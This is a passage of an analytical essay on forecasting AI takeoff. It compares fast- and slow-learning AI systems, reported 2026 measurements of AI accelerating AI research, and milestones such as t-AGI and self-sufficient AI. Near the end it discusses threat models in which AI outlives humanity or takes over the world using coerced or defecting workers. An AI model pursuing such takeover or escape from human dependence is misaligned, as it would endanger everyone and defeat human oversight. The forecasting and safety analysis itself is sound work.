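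The closest thing to the narrow fast learner in Davidson's account is a discontinuity, which he defines as more than ten years of progress at earlier rates happening all at once. He gave about a 6 percent chance to a substantial discontinuity around the human level. An AI that went from 5 to 100 percent coverage when the earlier trend was five points a year would qualify, because it would skip 19 years of progress. In the example with both systems, the jump from 90 to 100 percent skips only two years, so it would not count as a discontinuity even though a new kind of system had taken over. The 6 percent therefore can't be used as an estimate of how likely a fast learner is.

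### A shorter takeoff can mean a later AGI

In Davidson's model, a fast takeoff goes with an early AGI when AGI turns out to be easier to build than expected, because that leaves less room for a gap and more unused chips for crossing it. If the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, a faster takeoff goes with a later AGI, contrary to what people often assume. When he experimented with the model, Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter delayed 100%-AI by three years.

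Suppose 20%-AI would arrive in 2035 and 100%-AI in 2040. If takeoff lasts three years instead of five, 20%-AI arrives in 2040 and 100%-AI in 2043. Takeoff then starts five years later, and researchers go without AI's help for those five years.

A broad slow learner fits this pattern because it arrives early and can start helping then. But the pattern depends on which 20 percent of cognitive work the AI automates. AI that automated call centres, translation and bookkeeping might cover that share but do little for AI research. If so, its early arrival would not bring AGI closer.

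The two-for-three rule doesn't fit the narrow fast learner, because such a system changes how difficult AGI is. If someone finds a much better way for machines to learn, AGI arrives early and takeoff is short. A forecaster who applied the rule here would get both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

### How a slow learner could build a fast one

AI research is unusually well suited to a system that has broad abilities but learns slowly. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work because there is plenty of data on writing code, it rarely involves handling physical objects, and researchers know their own tasks and face few barriers to using AI on them. A system that would need years to learn how a particular hospital works can still write a training program, run it and read the results.

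Such a system could therefore do much of the search for a better learning algorithm without being a good learner itself. It might run thousands of variants of a training method, each with a clear score, and pass the promising ones to human researchers. Meanwhile, its coverage of the whole economy would rise slowly, because it would still fail at tasks it couldn't practise. If the search succeeded, a system using the new algorithm could learn those tasks directly.

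This is a plausible route to the combination in the table, with a slow start and a sudden end. It also means the fast learner's arrival would depend on the slow learner's progress, whereas in the earlier example the developer happened to finish the fast learner in 2029. If broad systems do much of the research, the better they get at it, the sooner the trend in coverage is likely to break. In that case, a forecaster should give less weight to the later years of the trend.

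The route depends on broad systems speeding up AI research, including the discovery of better ways to learn. By the end of 2026, there was much more evidence that they speed up AI research in general than that they speed up this kind of discovery.

### The speed-up in 2026

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly described the gain in research speed from AI as large but less than a doubling. In a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a doubling and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

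Soon afterwards, the outside evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's data and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training computation and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

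The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The scores may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or the company's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

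METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same figure Lifland and colleagues used for their forecasts. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

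If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, its effect on the researchers themselves must be much larger. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms are only part of progress, and the rest comes from more training computation, which AI is not yet speeding up. For the total to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of all growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

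Researchers also need computation for experiments. In the simple model Cotra used, labour and experiments matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the rate of progress with the same number of chips therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed to perhaps ten times the original amount. This roughly matches an informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that the internal models made them about twelve times as productive, though neither figure is precise. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

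Other methods put a lower cap on the gains from faster coding. Kwa, also at METR, tried to infer researchers' gains from how much code they produce. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and extra code can't replace that work, even instant coding can only double their output. A tenfold gain requires AI to help with nearly everything a researcher does, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Colleagues at METR disagreed with some of Kwa's assumptions.

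Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The article appeared in October 2026, the same month the company published its safety and security report on *Gemini 4 Argon*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company credited Argon's unusually high score to more computation and investment. In an interview that The News International published at the end of November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

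The two companies may have been at different stages. Anthropic's numbers changed quickly. Lifland and colleagues tested their model against a 1.2-fold speed-up from AI in May and a 1.7-fold one in November. Part of the difference may come from which models people count. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI.) METR's figures for Anthropic seem the stronger evidence because an outside group examined the data, but one company's index is a narrow basis for conclusions about the whole field.

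A speed-up of 1.7 is close to the 1.8 that Davidson associated with automating 40 percent of AI research tasks, at about the time of 20%-AI. Taken at face value, that would put the start of takeoff near late 2026, well before most of his simulations did. The comparison is loose because the 1.8 is for research and the 1.7 is for all progress at one company.

Lifland and colleagues expect the rest to follow quickly. The speed-up was five months ahead of their group's *AI 2027* scenario. Even without further acceleration, a straight-line forecast of AI's research judgement would reach a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Keeping only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November moves the median to February 2027, because the model includes the further speed-up that better AI would cause. Requiring the runs to match the May figure as well makes the date later, because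 it implies slower growth since May. They also used a simple model of Davidson's, which gives superintelligence in about a year if better software alone is enough to keep the loop going.

### Faster progress towards what?

The measurements at Anthropic concern well-specified tasks, which suit a system that learns broadly but slowly. A company could double its progress on such tasks while its models remained unable to learn an editor's preferences or a laboratory's slides. Task coverage would then rise faster but level off at about the same point.

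An Epoch AI test comes closer to the second claim. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. It is related to the self-distillation that might let models keep what they learn on the job. The models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, and their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

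The test was an early version and covered only one technique. It used the models available to outsiders in October, while Anthropic's researchers were using stronger ones. In mathematics, AI had also found constructions that experts called completely new, so there is no general reason to think it can't invent things. But the test suggests that AI's ability to speed up research did not yet come with an ability to find better ways to learn. The models were much better at improving a score by trying many variations of an idea than at finding a promising idea to start from.

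### Thirty person-years or millions

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once a new, brain-like kind of AI does anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years, most of them presumably done by AI. In calendar time, he expects the gap to be two years at most, and possibly zero if a single training run produces both the first impressive results and superintelligence.

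He argues that language models became capable quickly because they imitated human text, but that this naturally limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system couldn't take this shortcut and would have to learn from scratch, so most of the work would go into getting it to the point where anyone took notice. He compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but taking it far beyond that level takes little more.

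He also thinks AI could improve well beyond the human level. Developers could add neurons, run the system faster, make it more curious, or copy it and combine what the copies learn. If they got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

The opposing case, most closely associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that developers could use these same advantages earlier, to make up for weaknesses in systems still below human level. A large, fast system with a mediocre learning algorithm would then be useful before a better one arrived, and progress would look smooth. One of Christiano's tests for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore average about 19 percent a year over those four years before it reached 100 percent in any one year.

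Byrnes answers that progress would be smooth only if something slowed it down. If size, speed and copies are all easy to add, they can't be what limits the pace. Some other obstacle would have to let a system do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

Much of what people do gets slow feedback from the world, so even a system that understands chemistry or business in general has to wait for experiments and customers. It might still become a superb mathematician, but it would take longer to surpass people at every kind of work. A new algorithm might also have faults that appear only after months of use. Language models have needed a long series of improvements, which is some evidence for the gradual view. Byrnes added a note in July 2026 saying that this history is partly misleading, and that the improvements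 that did matter came from language models' dependence on data and computation, which brain-like AI would not share. His estimate concerns an algorithm that nobody has found, so experience with existing systems can't confirm or refute it directly.

The two views explain a fast takeoff differently. In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which intelligence improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. Forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues expect AI to multiply the effort faster than the difficulty rises. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once researchers have the right approach, so even a small team's effort would be enough.

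Both could be right at once. Fifteen researchers would need two years to do 30 person-years of work. If AI made them ten times as productive and experiments didn't slow them down, they would need about ten weeks. If labour and experiments mattered equally, as in Cotra's simple model, progress would be only about three times as fast and the work would take between seven and eight months. Byrnes would object that language models will be no more than useful tools in this research, but even his own upper estimate is only two years.

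A takeoff of this kind could still look long by Davidson's measure. Byrnes expects the new AI to appear when language models are better, cheaper and far more common than in 2025. Those models might have passed 20 percent coverage years earlier, and the measured takeoff would have started then. The period that matters most in Byrnes's account would be a short stretch at the end of it.

### Learning through use

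Sutskever imagines a fast learner that gains most of its skills by working after release. Patel suggested in response that such a learner could lead to something like superintelligence without any AI research. Copies of one model could take different jobs throughout the economy, learn them all at the same time, and combine what they had learned into a single model. People can't merge their minds, so no person could have such a range of skills.

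If 1,000 copies of an AI model each spend three months learning a different job, a merged model can do all 1,000 jobs after three months plus the time needed to merge them. One copy learning the jobs one after another would need 250 years. The merged model might also make connections that no specialist could, such as using an engineering method to solve a problem in drug manufacture.

Merging is the uncertain part because two copies might learn conflicting habits. A good salesperson and a good auditor, for example, should react differently to an optimistic forecast. Adjusting the weights for one job could also damage skills that another copy had just gained. Developers could instead train a new model on the copies' collected records, but this could preserve mistakes, as can happen when they retrain language models on their own work.

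Whether merging succeeds hardly matters for some measures of takeoff. Davidson's markers allow many separate systems to share the work, so 1,000 specialised copies would cover 1,000 jobs even if they were never merged. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI requires one system, so the copies might not qualify until they were successfully merged. The same copies could therefore complete takeoff by Davidson's definition while still being far from it by the AI Futures Project's.

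Patel asked whether learning on this scale would cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever answered by forecasting rapid economic growth, held back by regulation and the slower parts of the world, and added that countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. He thought even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it gradually.

Davidson treats obstacles such as regulation, caution and slow customers as part of impact takeoff, which he expected to run years behind capabilities. That separation works much less well for Sutskever's learner, which has to do a job in order to learn it, than for a system that has its skills before anyone uses it. The same obstacles would delay the learner's capabilities as well as its impact. If hospitals refuse to use it for three years, it can't learn hospital work in that time, so the refusal keeps both its current coverage and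 its effect on hospitals low.

A company might avoid part of this delay by keeping its best system for its own research, where it needs nobody's permission. Davidson thought companies would have a strong reason to do so. He gave about a 15 percent chance that, when AI first became able to disempower humanity, it would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, equivalent to about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. In that case, the system would become excellent at AI research while still knowing little about most other work. How fast it then spread through the economy would depend on how much of each job it could learn through reading and simulation, and how much it could learn only in the workplace.

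## Which milestones would catch both kinds of system?

Several researchers have proposed milestones that don't rely on counting tasks, and some of these might catch even a system that a company uses only for its own research. A good milestone would catch the narrow fast learner, avoid counting the broad slow learner too soon, and be preceded by some sign that it was near.

### Beating experts who have limited time

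*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a scale. A t-AGI is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about short texts, a one-hour AGI would diagnose patients and learn the rules of new games, and a one-month AGI would supervise large projects and become proficient in new fields. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects almost always break down into smaller ones.

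The scale therefore tests some learning, but people do much of their learning outside the time that t measures. In a reply to Ngo, Byrnes described spending a month or two working out how a new type of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, would perform. Afterwards Byrnes could answer questions about the design almost at once. Each answer is a one-second task, but it depends on weeks of learning. Ngo considered such questions unfair and would treat the whole month of research as the task. That works for research, but employers often hire people who have already done the learning, and t doesn't include the time it took them.

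Ngo says the framework compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time, t. If the AI may spend some of its time studying, the narrow fast learner qualifies, because it can prepare for three months before attempting a one-hour task. The broad slow learner then qualifies too, because it can prepare for three years. It might qualify even without preparing, since it already does 85 percent of tasks and Ngo requires only "most". One commenter suggested recording the power and time the AI uses as well as t, which would at least distinguish the two systems.

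Another reader objected that people take longer than a year to become surgeons. Breaking that project into parts doesn't help, because ten students can't each learn a tenth of surgery and then combine their skills in one surgeon.

METR's time horizons come closest to measuring t, though they mostly cover software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the people AI is compared with have about five years of relevant experience but don't know the particular project. The comparison therefore leaves out the advantage people gain from months in a job, which the broad slow learner lacks.

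*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Slow learning may explain part of the gap, but real research is also messier and harder to check than benchmark tasks. Models also did poorly on some of METR's tests of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

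The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that rate, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date when horizons reach one month by only about five months.

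That calculation assumes every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to go from days to months.

### The employer's choice

The AI Futures Project defines its automated coder milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

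The engineers may still be needed. Suppose engineers and AI together finish 100 projects a month, AI without the engineers would finish 40, and the engineers without AI would finish 10. If the company had to choose between them, it would keep the AI, even though losing the engineers would cut its output by 60 percent.

The test would still usefully require the AI to handle the company's own code after everyone hired to work on it had left. Familiarity with that workplace would therefore matter, unlike in METR's tasks.

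A narrow fast learner would pass the test soon after its developer trained it to program, even if it learned nothing else, though its current coverage might rise by only a few percentage points. A developer that wanted help with AI research would probably choose programming first, so the test is unlikely to miss such a system for long.

The broad slow learner would probably pass early too, because programming offers plenty of practice and quick feedback. That result would be accurate for programming, and premature only if a forecaster took it as a sign that the system could learn other jobs.

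No company is likely to face the choice directly, so forecasters must rely on indirect evidence such as uplift. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites a survey in which Anthropic's employees put their coding uplift at about 4x on average, and a METR study that found only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR's figure is probably too low. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, so the study missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is also weak evidence of the preference the milestone describes.

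Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the public code written by 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate for a single day's work exceeded 24 hours on 8 percent of contributor-days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

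Revenue can be a misleading milestone for both kinds of system, because a broad slow learner might earn its developer a lot of money while a narrow fast learner still in the laboratory earns nothing.

### Scoring the speed of adaptation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want researchers to aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They call this superhuman adaptable intelligence and measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, they think testing a system on them one by one would never end.

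Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that people are generally intelligent. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is poor at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objects that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough of these. Forecasters can mostly avoid this dispute, because they care about work that people actually do.

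Measuring adaptation speed would reveal a narrow fast learner even if its initial skills were close to zero. But the definition requires the system to exceed humans, so one that could reach the level of an ordinary professional in any job within three months would not qualify, even though it would transform the economy.

The definition also sets no limit on how long a system may take to adapt to a new task. A broad but slow learner that eventually surpassed people at everything would qualify, even if it needed three years for each new task. It would get a low speed score, but forecasters can't use that score to date a milestone until someone decides what speed is enough.

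Goldfeder and colleagues say that definitions based on learning have a clear metric, but don't propose a test. An evaluator would have to find tasks that were new to the system and decide how much data, computing power and human help to allow. Games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 meet these requirements only for very short tasks. The evaluator would also have to weight the tasks, because a system may learn some much faster than others. The definition leaves "utility" open and mentions economic value as one possible measure. An evaluator who chose economic value would use the same weights as task coverage.

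### AI that could survive without people

Cotra proposed another milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It is reached when AI systems have enough supporting physical infrastructure, including power stations, chip factories and robots, that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

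This milestone depends partly on deployment. AI might be able to run the whole supply chain but not meet it because people still maintain the power stations. Cotra sees this as an advantage, and expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations quickly once they can.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers knew was never written down. Cotra answers that developers may already have trained AI on that knowledge, or that AI may be good enough at learning to work it out by trial and error. So a broad system could prepare for each job beforehand, or a fast learner could pick it up when needed.

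Preparation alone would probably not be enough for long, because machines fail in unexpected ways and supplies run out, leaving limited time to respond. If a new fault destroys the pumps in a chip factory and there are spares for only six months, a system must learn the repair within six months to keep the factory running. A broad slow learner that needs three years would fail, so self-sufficiency is a good test for excluding it.

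It would catch the narrow fast learner very late, though, because the learner would also need enough reliable, dexterous robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, but Lee's median is 50 years, mainly because human hands are hard to match and robots break down. In the meantime, a fast learner could take over most office work and a great deal of science.

Nobody can test self-sufficiency directly, but researchers could track how many people the AI supply chain still needs. Cotra guesses it needs tens of millions today. Lee thinks AI might be able to run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. Running a society this way would depend much more on what AI knows and can learn than on robots' dexterity.

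| Milestone | Catches the narrow fast learner? | Avoids counting the broad slow learner too soon? | Visible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current coverage | Only after it has learned the tasks | Only with a threshold near 100% | Yes, by testing |
| t-AGI | Yes, if the AI may study first | Not if "most" means just over half | Partly, through time horizons in software |
| Automated coder | Yes, once it can program | Only as a verdict on programming | Indirectly, through uplift |
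| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Yes, if it will exceed humans | Only with a time limit | No agreed test yet |
| Self-sufficient AI | Yes, but late | Probably | Partly, by counting the people AI still needs |

### Why keep counting tasks?

Current coverage has two practical advantages over the alternatives. An evaluator can test a finished system in a few weeks and repeat the test with the next one. Because the tasks have economic weights, an economist can also use the result to estimate how much output is at stake. An economist can't make that estimate just from knowing that a system is a one-day AGI or has a high adaptation speed.

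Coverage is also closer to what employers and workers experience. A firm can't replace its payroll staff with a system that could learn payroll but hasn't, so a low score for an untrained fast learner is accurate for decisions about the next few months.

Forecasters who look for other evidence still use task counts. One method in the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues relies on task coverage within a single company. It extends a graph of how much of Anthropic's research and development has been automated by AI, task by task.

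Adding longer tasks to the lists would also reduce the error. Cotra thinks AI agents do worse on long, open-ended projects partly because they are poor at learning on the job and remembering flexibly. Six-month assignments would therefore reveal some slow-learning systems that two-hour tasks would miss.

More evidence about existing systems may not settle which definition is best. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on acquiring skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, but the result is plausible because the definitions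 measure different things. An evaluator could therefore report both performance and learning.

### Reporting two numbers

Milestones could catch both kinds of system by using two numbers based on the function C(T). The first would be current coverage, C(0). The second would be how long the system takes to become competent at tasks withheld from its training, for example the time it needs to learn half of the work it can't yet do.

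| System | Current coverage | Time to learn half of the missing work |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fast learner | 5% | 3 months |
| Learner with mixed times | 5% | 8 months |
| Broad slow learner | 85% | 3 years |

The first two systems have the same current coverage, but the second number shows that one learns faster. It also shows that the broad slow learner's 85 percent will rise slowly unless its developer finds a better way to teach it.

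The two measurements can also be combined to estimate coverage at a later date. Let F(T) be the share of the missing work, by value, that the system learns within time T. Then

C(T) = C(0) + (1 − C(0)) × F(T)

If a system can do 60 percent of the work now and learns three quarters of the rest within a year, its one-year coverage is 90 percent.

In practice, an evaluator would estimate F(T) from a sample of tasks. If the system learned 30 of 40 equally valuable withheld tasks within the year, the 95 percent range for F(T) would be roughly 62 to 88 percent, which would put one-year coverage between about 85 and 95 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish this system from one that learned almost nothing, but not to show whether it had crossed a 90 percent threshold.

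The second number can rise even when the system learns as fast as before, because it depends on which tasks are still missing. Suppose a system can't yet do 100 equally valuable tasks, of which 60 would take it a month each and 40 would take a year each. If it trained on them all at once, it could learn half of them in a month. After it has learned the easy 60, the number jumps to a year. A developer could exploit this by submitting an early version with few skills, because more of its missing tasks would be easy.

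Giving every system the same new tasks would prevent this. The evaluator could invent a company with its own products, records and rules or, as Byrnes suggested in the exchange with Ngo, build a machine unlike anything described on the internet. The formula would then be only a rough guide, because an invented job may be easier or harder than the real work a system can't do.

### Gaming and cost

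Developers could still improve their scores by training on many similar tasks, as ARC Prize believes happened with its grid puzzles. They could also assign fifty engineers to help with a task when a customer would have only two, or leave out tasks their system failed to learn. An outside evaluator would therefore need to keep the tasks secret, fix the amount of help, and count every failure. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who certifies the results, and who may change the threshold. Those questions matter because a company that sells AI would gain from a good score.

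The test's tasks would be hard to keep secret. An AI system learning a job over several months would produce extensive records, and a developer that kept them could train its next model on the same tasks. METR already requires providers to retain no data from its private tasks. A long learning test would need a similar rule and new tasks for each round.

A one-year learning test would also take much longer than existing tests. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day but usually need at least one or two weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so at that pace the result of a one-year test might describe a model four or five versions old.

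A three-month test would be a reasonable compromise. It would show how much a system learned in that time, but not how long it would need to learn the rest. If each of 40 tasks required two engineers and one specialist, the test would take 30 person-years of work. At $200,000 per person-year, the labor would cost $6 million, and computing power would be extra. Few academic groups could afford that, but it would be a small expense for a leading AI company or a government.

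### Which decision is the warning for?

A labour ministry mainly needs to know which occupations AI can take over and how soon employers will use it. Current coverage of each occupation is a good starting point, but retraining programmes also depend on time to competence. If people need two years to train for a new occupation and AI needs three months, AI may be able to do the work before the first class graduates. If AI needs six years, graduates could have about four years of work before AI can do the job. A self-sufficiency milestone would be almost useless here, because many workers might lose their jobs long before robots could maintain a power station.

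People preparing for dangerous AI need a warning before AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because AI would need it before it could kill everyone without destroying itself, but adds that AI might take over the world while still relying on people for physical work. Once the AI supply chain needs only hundreds or thousands of people, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to run it.

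Research uplift and time to competence could give warning sooner. Lifland and colleagues are already calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown, largely because of the acceleration at one company. Their evidence is uncertain, and METR could publish only part of what it saw at that company. But safety planners have good reason to act on weaker evidence than a labour ministry would accept, because a false alarm would delay useful technology, while a missed warning might be impossible to correct.

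Investors can lose money from either mistake. If they treat a broad slow learner as a replacement for all workers, they may pay for data centres that its customers don't need. If they overlook a fast learner, they may buy assets that it makes worthless. For example, a company might spend $500 million on practice environments for 200 occupations. Its advantage would last if every competitor also needed them, but not if one competitor's system could learn each job in three months by working alongside the staff. Coverage and revenue would show how well the investment was doing now, but investors would also need to know how fast competitors' systems learn to judge how long the advantage would last, and competitors may prefer to keep that secret.
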